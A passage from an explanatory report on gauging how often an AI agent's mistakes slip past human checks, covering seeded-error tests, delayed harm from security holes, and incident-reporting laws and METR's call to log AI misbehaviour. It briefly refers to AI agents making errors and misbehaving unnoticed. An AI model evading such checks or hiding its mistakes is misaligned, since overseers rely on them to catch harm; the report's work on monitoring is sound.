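Seeding errors gives a provider more test cases. The chemical company could put 50 wrong part numbers into draft orders, count how many its technicians report, and cancel any of those orders that get through. If the technicians reported five, the estimated detection rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 22%. For independent sessions, the bound would then be between 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 9.0 × 10⁻⁶. The estimated detection rate is probably too high for the agent's own mistakes, because training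 may already have removed the obvious ones. Real mistakes found in earlier audits would make a harder test.

Some harm appears long after a session ends, so somebody has to go back to old sessions to find it. Suppose security holes take a year on average to cause visible harm, with an equal chance of causing it each month. Checking after 30 days would find 8% of them, after 90 days 22%, and after a year 63%. By then the provider may have replaced the model several times, so the result would describe a version that few people still use. Experts who inspect the code can find holes before they cause harm, but will miss any they don't recognise.

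Companies also need a reason to record and share what they find. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log cases of misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. California and New York have passed laws requiring some reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

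These laws will improve the record of severe incidents more than that of ordinary failures. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it does not help with failures that nobody has noticed. The state's definition of a critical incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it excludes a wrong alarm limit that an engineer corrects in time. The duty to report also falls on the model's developer, although the chemical company is more likely to see the mistake. US law had a similar gap when the Therac-25 accidents began.
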